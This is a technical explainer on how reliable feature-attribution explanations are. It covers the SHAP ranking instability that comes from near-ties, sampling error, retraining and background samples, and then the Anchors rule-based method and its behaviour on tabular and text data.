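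Oh also measured how often similar scores hide different roles in models trained on real data. The method compares a feature's effect on typical background cases with its effect when the other features have the values of the case being explained. It labels the feature by whether the others leave its effect unchanged, amplify it, make it redundant, switch it off or reverse it. Oh applied this to random forests that predicted insurance charges, wine quality, house prices and bicycle rentals, and compared pairs of SHAP values with the same sign that differed by at most 10%. Between 45% and 57% of these pairs had different labels.

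The percentages are rough because they cover only the quarter of feature scores that had a confident label, and because the method identified redundant and switched-off features only about three-quarters of the time in tests with known answers. But even if the percentages were much lower, it would be unsafe to assume that features with equal bars play the same part in a prediction.

Interaction indices have the drawback of producing long explanations. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs, so a chart of 20 bars becomes a list of 210 numbers. Pair scores also include interactions among larger groups. For the four-condition model, the index of Dhamdhere and colleagues gives four single scores of 0.0625 and six pair scores of about 0.115, and a reader still couldn't tell that the model requires all four conditions. Listing every interaction would show this, but 20 features have more than a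 million possible groups. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, in which the full list is the most faithful explanation and the hardest to interpret.

Researchers can also choose among several indices, which can disagree. For a model that outputs 1 when at least two of three features are present, the index of Dhamdhere and colleagues gives each pair a third of the credit, while the older Shapley interaction index gives each pair zero.

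### Many small effects

Scores can be nearly equal even when a model has no interactions. Suppose a model adds up 41 weighted yes-or-no features, coded +1 and −1, with both answers equally common. One feature has a weight of 5, and the other forty have weights of 0.5. If an applicant has +1 on all of them, the prediction is 25 points above average. The strongest feature has the largest SHAP value, 5, but the forty weak ones together contribute 20 points.

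The ten highest-scoring features would account for only 9.5 of the 25 points. SHAP's waterfall chart, which shows ten rows by default, would name nine features and combine the other 32 into one bar of 16 points, the longest in the chart. For an applicant whose weak features are evenly split between +1 and −1, the 32 combined effects could cancel, leaving a bar of zero length.

Such cancellation is common when features are independent. The forty weak features together outweigh the strong one for only about 8% of applicants. Global rankings hide this because they average absolute values. The strong feature has a global importance of 5 and each weak one has 0.5, so the weak features' bars add up to 20. But their combined effect on an applicant averages only about 2.5 points in either direction, half that of the strong feature. Adding a group's attributions is correct for a single prediction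 if the signs are kept, but adding the group's bars in a global chart can greatly overstate its importance.

### Sampling error and near-ties

When scores are close, their order may also be an accident of the calculation. Where software estimates SHAP values by random sampling, running it again can give a different ranking. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate how many samples each of two features needs before their order is statistically secure:

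$$n = \left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

$\hat\phi_i$ and $\hat\phi_j$ are the two estimated scores, $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of the individual samples, and $z$ is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. If both standard deviations are 0.17, roughly as in the four-condition model, distinguishing scores that differ by 0.1 takes about 22 samples per feature, and distinguishing scores that differ by 0.01 takes about 2,200.

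Goldwasser and Hooker tested rankings on neural networks trained on five datasets, explaining 30 cases from each and repeating every explanation 50 times. One dataset, German Credit, uses 20 features to describe 1,000 people. At an error rate of 5%, their test could not confirm even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the German Credit cases. They devised two algorithms that keep sampling until the ranking of the top features is confirmed. One of them, StableSHAP, concentrates its sampling on pairs of features whose order is still uncertain. For one person in a census dataset, marital status scored so far above the other features that it needed no samples beyond the initial 100. The other algorithm, SPRT-SHAP, could confirm which five features ranked highest but usually ran out of samples before confirming their order.

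Later work has reduced the computation needed to find the top features. In *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) compare all features using the same randomly drawn groups. An unusual group then tends to raise or lower several estimates together, which disturbs their order less than separate errors would. Their most efficient method, CMCS@K, aims to find the top five features with at least 99% probability, allowing mistakes only among features within 0.0005 of the cutoff. The guarantee assumes that the sampling errors are normally distributed, and it doesn't cover the order of the five.

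The number of evaluations this saves varies widely. Exact SHAP values for 14 features require 16,384 evaluations of $v$. For individual predictions of an income model with 14 features, CMCS@K needed 14,406 on average, only slightly fewer. For a text sentiment model, also with 14 features, it needed 568,261, about 35 times as many as the exact calculation. It did far better on a global measure of importance for the 20 German Credit features, needing 16,437 evaluations, whereas the exact calculation takes more than a million.

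Taking more samples reduces the sampling error but not the error in approximating $v$ itself. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide which pieces of context to keep, separates these two errors. Global rankings are also uncertain because they rest on a limited set of cases. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* gives confidence intervals for a feature's average absolute SHAP value, which its authors say no earlier method could provide. These intervals describe how the features relate to the real outcome, not how a particular model uses them.

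None of these methods can determine an order among features that are exactly tied. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, present RAMPART, which repeatedly fits models to random subsets of the data and discards the lower-ranked half of the features. They prove that it finds the correct order with high probability, but only if no two of the top features are equally important. Kolpaczki and colleagues allow ties and count any choice among tied features as correct. In the four-condition model, all four true scores are 0.234, so chance determines which condition comes first in an estimated chart.

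## How reliable is the top of a SHAP ranking in experiments?

Researchers can test a SHAP ranking directly on simulated data, because they choose the true effect of every feature. In real data the true ranking is unknown, but researchers can still check whether the same feature comes first when they retrain the model or rerun SHAP on the same model.

### Recovering a known order

*Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), by Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England employees writing in their own names, reports a simulation with two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features each. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, as in many credit and economic datasets. The outcome in both was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the weights gave a true order of importance.

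They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, which measures the loss of accuracy after shuffling one feature's values. They measured how well each ranking matched the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones. They repeated the procedure 500 times.

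For the top ten features, agreement was close to 1 when the features were independent. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three strongest features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, and features with little or no effect often ranked high. These figures cover all four explanation methods, so they don't measure SHAP alone.

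The true weights are a fair standard for judging a SHAP ranking if the reader wants to learn what drives the outcome, but not if they want to know what the model does. Suppose an outcome is $2x_1 + 1.7x_3$ plus noise, all features have variance 1, and an irrelevant feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. A ridge regression with a moderate penalty (0.1 times the sum of squared weights, added to the average squared error) gives the three features weights of about 1.45, 0.45 and 1.55. Marginal SHAP then ranks $x_3$ first, which is correct for the model, even though $x_1$ has a larger effect on the outcome.

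The simulation therefore combines errors made in fitting the model with errors made in explaining it. These are easiest to separate for linear regression. With 50,000 rows and mostly weak correlations, it should estimate the weights accurately, and marginal SHAP ranks the features of a linear model by weight times spread. If a SHAP ranking of that model were far from the true order, the main cause would be the explanation or differences in how much the features vary. For the other three models, a wrong ranking may correctly describe a model that learned the wrong weights. Either way, users who assume the top feature is the main driver of the outcome will often be wrong, and with a single dataset they can't tell which of the 500 runs theirs resembles.

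### Gradient boosting and the first feature chosen

When features overlap, many models can predict about equally well while relying on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The models' SHAP rankings can therefore differ even when each ranking is correct for its own model.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, trace part of the disagreement to the way gradient boosting works. Boosting fits each new tree $h_t$ to the residuals, the errors that the earlier trees have left:

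$$r_t = y - \sum_{s<t} h_s(x)$$

Let A and B be two highly correlated features, such as the perimeter and the area of a tumour cell. On their account, the credit piles up on one of them as follows:

1. A and B would improve the first tree by nearly the same amount. A tiny difference, often due to the random sample of rows, decides between them, and the tree splits on A.
2. Subtracting that tree's output removes part of the signal that A and B share, so both become less useful to the next tree.
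3. A keeps a slight advantage, because the splits on A have shaped the errors that remain.
4. Over hundreds of trees the advantage accumulates. A collects most of the splits, and SHAP gives it most of the credit.

With a different random seed, B might go first. It would then rank above A, even though the predictions would hardly change. Caraker and colleagues call this first-mover bias.

The third step is open to doubt. If each stage of boosting fitted a straight line instead of a tree, B would become the better choice after a stage that used A. Suppose the outcome has a covariance of 1 with each feature, and the two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Subtracting 0.1A from the outcome lowers its covariance with A to 0.90 but with B only to 0.91, so B is the better choice at the next stage. Trees with several levels can behave differently, but the evidence for first-mover bias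 has to come from experiments.

In the most direct experiment, Caraker and colleagues simulated five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9 and measured the top feature's share of the group's total importance. That share rose steadily as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the SHAP values.

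### Averaging over independent models

Their averaging method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains 200 models with XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, using randomly chosen settings. Each tree sees only 10% to 50% of the features, which forces different models to use different members of a correlated group. DASH discards the less accurate models, selects up to 30 that differ most in the features they use, and averages their marginal SHAP values.

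The main simulation used 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five. The groups differed in their effect on the outcome, but the features within a group were equally important. Caraker and colleagues generated new data and retrained everything 50 times at each level of correlation. They defined stability as the average rank correlation between the global SHAP rankings from different repetitions. The last column of the table shows how much the top five features overlapped between repetitions.

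| Model or models explained | Stability, correlation 0 | Stability, correlation 0.9 | Top-five overlap, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.55 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.43 |
| Average of 30 models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.92 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.86 |

Stability scores were high for every method, because strong groups of features are easy to tell from weak ones and most pairs of features belong to different groups. The top of the ranking was much less reliable. With the usual practice of explaining the best single model, only about half of the top five features stayed the same. A random forest had a stability of 0.978 but a top-five overlap of 0.375. A high rank correlation over 50 features is therefore weak evidence that the top few are right.

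The very large model had as many trees in total as DASH and also limited the features each tree could use, yet it was the least stable of the four. Caraker and colleagues take this as strong evidence that training trees in sequence causes the instability. But the large model was also the least stable when the features were uncorrelated, and its prediction error was higher (0.733 against 0.591 for DASH at a correlation of 0.9), so first-mover bias can't explain the whole gap. Averaging also reduces random variation from any source, so its success shows that retraining and averaging work but is weaker evidence about why single models disagree.

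Retraining with different seeds was as stable as DASH in this simulation, so DASH's model selection added little. The selection helped more when the outcome depended on squares and products of the features. In that case, at a correlation of 0.9, stability was 0.887 for DASH, 0.857 for retraining with different seeds and 0.811 for the best single model.

Results on real data depended heavily on how strongly the features were correlated. The Breast Cancer dataset has 30 measurements of cell nuclei, and 21 pairs of them have correlations above 0.9. Caraker and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the random seeds. The best single model had a stability of 0.376, so two runs could produce quite different rankings from the same patients. DASH raised stability to 0.925, and simple retraining raised it to 0.862. Choosing the best of 200 models instead of 30 lowered it slightly, to 0.339,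 because the selected model changed from run to run.

On a superconductor dataset with 81 features, DASH raised stability from 0.840 to 0.964, and the very large model lowered it to 0.721. On a California house-price dataset with eight features and weaker correlations, the best single model already scored 0.969, and the gain from DASH was too small to be statistically significant.

Caraker and colleagues also report that DASH rankings are more accurate on simulated data. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because they defined each feature's true importance as an equal share of its group's importance, and averaging tends to produce equal shares. The stability results don't depend on this definition.

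### The impossibility theorem

In a companion paper, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking method can avoid the conflict between models. They consider three properties that a user might want from a ranking of features:

- Faithful: if the model being explained gives feature $j$ more importance than feature $k$, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
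- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other, with no ties.

The theorem needs a single assumption, which they call the Rashomon property. For some pair of features $j$ and $k$, training can produce a model $f$ that gives $j$ more importance and a model $f'$ that gives $k$ more:

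$$\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$$

Here $\varphi_j(f)$ is the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, for example its average absolute SHAP value. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other. Suppose it ranks $j$ above $k$ for $f$. A stable ranking then does the same for $f'$. But $k is more important than $j$ in $f'$, so a faithful ranking must put $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts $k$ above $j$ instead, the same contradiction arises with $f$. Therefore, no ranking can have all three properties.

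The proof shows that one fixed order cannot match two models that rank the features differently, and it does not depend on SHAP, decision trees or even correlation. It assumes that such models exist, which Caraker and colleagues show is true whenever two features play symmetric roles in the data and the training procedure favours neither. If a model relies more on $j$, swapping its inputs for $j$ and $k$ gives a model that relies more on $k$ and is exactly as accurate on average. The same argument applies to conditional SHAP if the two features have equal causal effects and matching positions among the causes.

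High correlation alone does not make the order of two features in a SHAP ranking unreliable. In 50 XGBoost models of the Breast Cancer data, the features called worst perimeter and worst area had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order differed between two models 48% of the time. Mean area and mean concave points had a correlation of 0.82 but unequal importance, and their order differed only 2% of the time. Among 32,581 loans from Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated and none changed order. A borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed three times as much.

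The theorem's definition of faithfulness also doesn't distinguish between a fixed order that is wrong for 2% of models and one that is wrong for half of them. A user can tolerate the first but not the second, so the rate of reversals matters more in practice than the impossibility result.

### Bounds that need more assumptions

The same paper calculates how strongly gradient boosting favours the first feature chosen. These results are separate from the theorem and rest on further axioms. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. Another is that, with $T$ trees and a correlation of $\rho$, the first feature in a correlated group gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and each of the others gets $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of their importance:

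$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{first}}}{\varphi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The ratio grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Caraker and colleagues compared it with the ratio of split counts in XGBoost models that they trained on simulated data:

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Trees with one split | Trees three levels deep | Trees six levels deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
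| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

At high correlations the prediction is several times too large, and for trees three levels deep the ratio barely depends on correlation. A correction factor fitted to the results makes the formula much more accurate for trees with one split. The importance per split also varies considerably between features, which contradicts the first axiom. Caraker and colleagues checked their derivations with the proof assistant Lean, which confirms that the bounds follow from the axioms but not that real boosted trees satisfy those axioms. They describe the bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. First-mover bias thus appears to be real but much weaker than the formula predicts, though even a small advantage is enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied features.

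### How often rankings change

To find out how common reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 and counted a pair as unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. In 52 datasets, or 68%, at least one pair was unstable.

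The paper's introduction describes this as the most important feature changing in 68% of datasets, but the survey didn't measure that. The unstable pair could be twentieth and twenty-first in the ranking. Datasets with more features also have more pairs, so they are more likely to contain an unstable one by chance. This probably helps explain why the proportion rose from 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features to 93% of those with 20 or more. The survey also didn't compare these pairs with uncorrelated ones, some of which would change order too if their importance were similar. The results show that a full ranking with no ties is rarely justified, but not how often the leading feature is wrong.

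Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary, bonus and overtime, and three unrelated features. They trained 25 models, and for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on the model. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which affected 10.8% of refused applicants. Telling an applicant that their salary was too low is much the same as telling them that their bonus was too low, so part of this instability is harmless if the reader knows that both are income. The instability matters more if a lender has to state one specific reason, or if one feature of a correlated pair stands in for a protected characteristic and an auditor wants to know whether the model relies on that feature.

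### Stability brings back the spread

Averaging scores across models avoids the contradiction in the theorem by giving up completeness, since it can leave features tied. If two features play symmetric roles, each ranks higher in half of the models, and their average scores approach the same value as the number of models grows.

A tie accurately describes two interchangeable features, but it brings back the credit sharing that a single boosted model may have avoided. In the earlier example of the lender with five identical income columns, if each boosted model puts the whole income weight on whichever column it happened to split on first, that column scores 10 and ranks above the other feature, which scores 4. Only the choice of column varies from model to model.

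Averaging over many models gives each income column a score of 2, because it scores 10 in a fifth of the models and 0 in the rest. The averaged ranking is stable, but it puts the other feature first, even though an income column ranked first in every model. Averaging removes the arbitrary choice between income columns but hides the fact that income matters most.

Exact ties also require many models. If the average difference between two features' importance is $\Delta$ and it varies between models with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the chance that an average over $M$ models puts them in the wrong order is approximately

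$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For worst perimeter and worst area, $\Delta/\sigma$ was about 0.15. One model gets the order wrong about 44% of the time, and reducing this to 5% would take about 120 models. In the experiment, averages of 25 models still disagreed 29.8% of the time. Averages of 50 never did, but probably only because there were just 50 models to average.

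A chart of averaged scores therefore still shows an order among features that are practically tied. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least five models and testing whether the average difference between two features' scores is large compared with its standard error. If it isn't, they advise reporting the two features as tied. Another method they tested leaves two features unranked when their confidence intervals overlap. In simulated data, it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs.

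Fixing the random seed also gives the same ranking every time, but this only hides the problem, because a small change to the data or settings can produce a model with a different ranking. An average over retrained models also doesn't explain the specific model a company uses. If that model relies on perimeter and ignores area, ranking the two as tied is the wrong explanation of its decisions. Caraker and colleagues therefore present DASH as a way to audit the ranking of a deployed model, which stays in use unchanged.

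### Different explanations of one decision

A SHAP ranking can change even when the model stays the same. SHAP replaces unknown features with values from a background sample. This sample often has only about 100 cases, because using the whole dataset takes too long. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hyunseung Hwang and four colleagues kept the model and the case fixed and compared the explanations from five different background samples.

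They found the largest effect on Give Me Some Credit, a ten-feature dataset of borrowers, where they explained a neural network's predictions for 9,000 people. The leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs, and for 67.7% of the borrowers it was not the same in all five runs. With the same type of network, the leading feature differed in only 4.4% of comparisons on German Credit and 5.9% on a diabetes dataset.

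The scores themselves had hardly changed. Hwang and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the SHAP values from two runs and compared it with the distance expected if a total score of 0.4 were divided among the features partly at random. For ten features, the lowest version of this baseline is about 0.125, and almost no pair of runs exceeded it on any dataset. A researcher who checked only the distances would have concluded that the explanations were stable.

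Both results can be true, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly tied features while barely affecting the distance. The baseline also makes the distances look smaller than they are. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit had defaulted, so many predictions, and the SHAP values that add up to them, were probably close to zero. A distance far below 0.125 can still be large compared with values that small.

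One applicant from German Credit shows what this can mean for a person. The network put the probability that the applicant was a bad risk at 94%. The five runs gave these scores:

| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
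| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

For one applicant, the top three features were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in another. The network was confident in its prediction, so confidence evidently doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. But this applicant was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

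Hwang and colleagues call the competing explanations internally valid, since each is a reasonable SHAP result for its own background sample. That description fits less well if the user wants a comparison with the whole population, because most of the variation is then estimation error, which larger samples reduce. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed between runs in 49% of comparisons when the background sample had 100 cases and in 19% when it had 1,600. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training cases removed nearly all the disagreement.

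A common shortcut is to replace the background data with a few representative points found by k-means clustering. The runs then agree with one another, but often on a different ranking from the one the full data gives. For a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training data in 89% of comparisons with k-means and 6% with random samples. Conditional SHAP didn't remove the disagreement either. On the diabetes data, the leading feature of the same type of network changed in 5.2% of comparisons with conditional SHAP and 7.1% with marginal SHAP.

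Whether retraining or rerunning SHAP causes more disagreement depends on the data. Retraining generally mattered more on the two small datasets, German Credit and diabetes, and the background sample mattered more on the two large ones. Caraker and colleagues also found that retraining mattered more on the Breast Cancer data, which has only 569 cases. Retraining a neural network made 87% of feature pairs unstable, whereas rerunning SHAP on one network with new samples of 50 background cases made only 11% unstable. A larger background sample would do little to stabilize explanations of that kind of model, because most of the disagreement comes from differences between the retrained models.

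## How does a rule-based explanation settle on a few conditions?

A rule-based explanation lists a few conditions that are true of the case and under which the model's prediction almost always stays the same. It gives no scores, so it avoids near-ties between them. The best-known method comes from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which calls such a rule an anchor. One of the paper's examples explains a prediction about a Lending Club loan. If the borrower's FICO credit score is between 649 and 699 and the loan is between $5,400 and $10,000, the model predicts a good loan.

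The model behind this rule has 400 boosted trees, but a reader needs only two facts about a loan to apply the rule. For borrowers with scores of 649 or less, one condition was enough to predict a bad loan. Sarpong and Commey point out that an anchor doesn't assign a number to each feature, so the rule doesn't show whether the credit score or the loan amount mattered more.

### Precision and coverage

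A rule $A$ is a set of conditions, and $A(z) = 1$ means that the case $z$ meets all of them. To test a rule for a case $x$, the method generates variations of the case from a perturbation distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and runs the model on them. The rule's precision is the share of variations meeting the rule that get the same prediction as $x$:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z|A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\big]$$

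The rule is an anchor if $x$ meets it and its precision is at least a threshold $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Because the method estimates precision from samples, they require the precision to reach the threshold with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is 0.05. Many rules may pass this test, so the method searches for the one with the highest coverage, which is the probability that the rule applies to a case drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.

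Suppose a model outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a rule explains a yes by fixing the features in $S$ at the applicant's values. The rule's precision is then the expected output when only those features are known, which is SHAP's value function $v(S)$. SHAP combines $v(S)$ across all sets of features, whereas the anchor method looks for one set for which $v(S)$ reaches 0.95 and reports only that set.

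### Growing a rule

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method builds a rule step by step:

1. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to every case.
2. It forms candidates by adding one more condition that is true of the case.
3. It estimates the precision of each candidate and keeps the best.
4. It stops if that candidate reaches the threshold, and otherwise returns to step 2.

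Step 3 could take many runs of the model, so Ribeiro and colleagues use KL-LUCB, an algorithm designed for problems like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. In each round, it runs the model on one new variation for the candidate with the highest average precision and one for the rival with the highest upper limit. This sampling stops when the rival's upper limit is at most 0.1 above the leader's lower limit. With 95% probability, the chosen candidate's precision is then within 0.1 of the best candidate's. Further sampling determines whether the chosen candidate's precision reaches 0.95.

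With a tolerance of 0.1, the choice between candidates of similar precision can depend on chance, much as the order of nearly tied SHAP values can depend on sampling error.

A method that builds a single rule this way can't undo a poor early choice, and it looks for a short rule without checking its coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates at each length and returns the anchor it finds with the highest coverage. Adding a condition can never increase coverage, so the search can drop any candidate that covers less than the best anchor so far. Each explanation in their paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing rules from earlier explanations.

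### Applying the rules to new cases

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors with simulated users, programs that applied each explanation to test data that had not been used to train the model. They compared anchors with LIME's simple local models, but not with SHAP. The three datasets covered adult incomes, re-arrest after prison and Lending Club loans. The table gives the results for boosted trees.

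| Dataset | Anchor precision | LIME precision, applied to all cases | Anchor coverage | LIME coverage at matched precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Re-arrest | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Lending | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |

For the last column, the simulated user applied a LIME explanation only when its prediction was confident enough. Ribeiro and colleagues tuned this confidence threshold on the test set to match the anchors' precision, which no real user could do. Anchors had higher coverage in four of the nine comparisons, which covered three types of model on each dataset.

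Anchors score higher on precision partly because an anchor specifies where it applies and a LIME explanation doesn't. But each anchor tends to have low coverage. The average anchor for the re-arrest model applied to only 5% of the people in the test set. Users can combine several rules, and ten well-chosen ones covered about half of that dataset.

A more recent comparison, *ProfileXAI* (2025), included SHAP. On datasets with 13 and 16 features, anchors needed three or four features by a measure of complexity, compared with about eight for SHAP.

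### Rules for two small models

The lender in the earlier example requires four conditions, and half of all applicants meet each one. For an applicant who meets all four, a rule with only three of them has a precision of 0.5, so the anchor lists all four. The equal SHAP scores didn't show that the applicant needs all four conditions.

The other lender approves anyone who meets at least one of two conditions. For an applicant who meets both, either condition alone has a precision of 1 and a coverage of one half. The anchor includes only one of them, and the definition doesn't determine which. A reader could easily conclude that the lender would have refused the applicant without that condition, although meeting the other would still have been enough for approval.

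If the conditions are not equally common, the anchor uses the one with higher coverage. Suppose 60% of applicants meet condition A and 20% meet condition B. The anchor then contains A because that rule applies to more people, even though either condition has the same effect on the decision. SHAP still gives each condition a score of 0.16.

If 80% of applicants meet each condition, 96% of all applicants get approved, and a rule with no conditions already passes the threshold, so the anchor is empty. Seldon's *Anchors*, the documentation for one software version of the method, explains that an empty anchor means the prediction rarely changes however the features vary, and that this can be typical of very imbalanced datasets.

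With a 5% tolerance, an anchor can also omit a condition the model requires. Suppose 97% of applicants meet one of the four conditions in the first example, and half meet each of the others. A rule with only the three less common conditions has a precision of 0.97, so the anchor omits the fourth. The lender would refuse an applicant who met those three conditions but not the fourth.

### Five columns that always agree

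When features are correlated, a rule-based method, like SHAP, must choose how to fill in the features it does not fix. Suppose a dataset has five binary columns that are all 1 in half of the rows and all 0 in the rest. The model predicts yes when at least three columns are 1, and the case being explained has a 1 in every column.

One way to generate variations is to draw a whole row from the data and overwrite the columns in the rule with 1s. This breaks the link between the fixed columns and the free ones. In half of the draws the free columns are all 0, and the model then outputs yes only if the rule fixes at least three columns. Another way is to draw only from rows that meet the rule, which preserves the link. Fixing one column at 1 then means that the other four are also 1.

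| Columns fixed at 1 | Precision if the link is broken | Precision if the link is preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two | 0.5 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

The shortest anchor needs three columns when the link between the columns is broken, and any of the ten possible sets of three will do. It needs only one column when the link is preserved, and any of the five will do. Each of these rules applies to half of the data, so coverage can't be used to choose between them. Both marginal and conditional SHAP give every column 0.1, because the columns play identical roles and their attributions must add up to 0.5.

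A one-column rule is correct for every row in the data, but changing the other four columns to 0 would change the answer to no. A three-column rule holds however the other two columns are changed, though no real row has exactly three 1s. The formula of Ribeiro and colleagues draws variations from the distribution in which the rule holds, which would preserve the link between the columns, but their procedure for tables breaks that link by fixing the rule's conditions and sampling the rest of the row as a whole. As with SHAP, a user has to find out which version the software implements.

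Breaking the link also makes the search harder. Fixing one or two columns leaves the precision at 0.5, so the search can't distinguish these columns from irrelevant ones. In a large table, it may add irrelevant conditions before it happens to pick three of the five. Keeping ten candidates reduces this risk but can't remove it.

Storing one column as five copies splits its SHAP score five ways, as in the earlier income example. When the link between the copies is preserved, they don't lengthen the anchor, but they turn one possible rule into five, and the user sees only one of them. An anchor is short because the method selects one sufficient set of conditions, which can hide equally good rules. A SHAP chart shows all five columns but doesn't show that one, or three, would have been enough.

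### A theory of anchors for text

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, worked out mathematically which words an anchor should contain. For a document, the rule is a set of words that must stay. The standard software creates variations of the document by replacing each of the other words, with probability 1/2, by a placeholder for an unknown word. Lopardo and colleagues study an idealised search that checks every possible rule. From the shortest rules with a precision of at least 0.95, it chooses the most precise, breaking ties at random.

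When either of two sets of conditions would be enough to produce a prediction, the search for an anchor provably picks the shorter one. Suppose a model calls a review positive when it contains either "good" or both "not" and "bad". If a review contains all three words, the anchor is "good". That is the simplest correct answer, but the reader doesn't learn that "not" and "bad" together would have produced the same prediction.

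A rule can omit a word the model requires if the review repeats that word enough times. Suppose a model requires both "very" and "good", and a review contains "good" once and "very" several times. The rule "good" fails only when a variation drops every "very". With four uses of "very", this happens with probability 1/16, so the precision is 93.75%, just below the threshold, and the anchor has to include "very". With five, the probability falls to 1/32 and the precision rises to 96.9%, so "good" is enough on its own. Lopardo and colleagues saw the same switch when they ran the standard software 100 times on each version of a review.

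For linear models that count words, the theory predicts that the search will add words with the largest positive coefficients first, after adjusting for how rare each word is, until the rule is precise enough. Experiments with logistic models supported this prediction best when the model was unsure. For Yelp reviews, Lopardo and colleagues measured the overlap between the anchor's words and the predicted ones as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sets. The overlap averaged 0.80 when the model's confidence was below 75%, but 0.35 over all positive reviews.

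They attribute the gap to the number of possible rules. A confident prediction stays the same when many words are removed, so many short rules pass the threshold, and the standard software picks among them at random. The explanations are therefore least reproducible for the predictions that look most clear-cut. But when they ran the software ten times on each restaurant review in a set, using a neural network, the overlap with the predicted words was the same every time for half of the reviews.

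Lopardo and colleagues proved that an exhaustive search with exact precision never includes a word that the model ignores, but the standard software sometimes does. In one experiment, the word "indie" had a coefficient of zero and still appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. The researchers suspect that the software's approximate search is the cause.

### Borderline cases and cut points

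Anchors need more conditions near a model's decision boundary, where small changes reverse the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whose chance of earning more than $50,000 was 57%, according to their model. The anchor needed nine of the 12 features in his record, including his age group, occupation, race and country. The rule applies to very few other people and reveals little except that the case is borderline. They suggest that a LIME explanation, which weighs each feature, may be more useful here.

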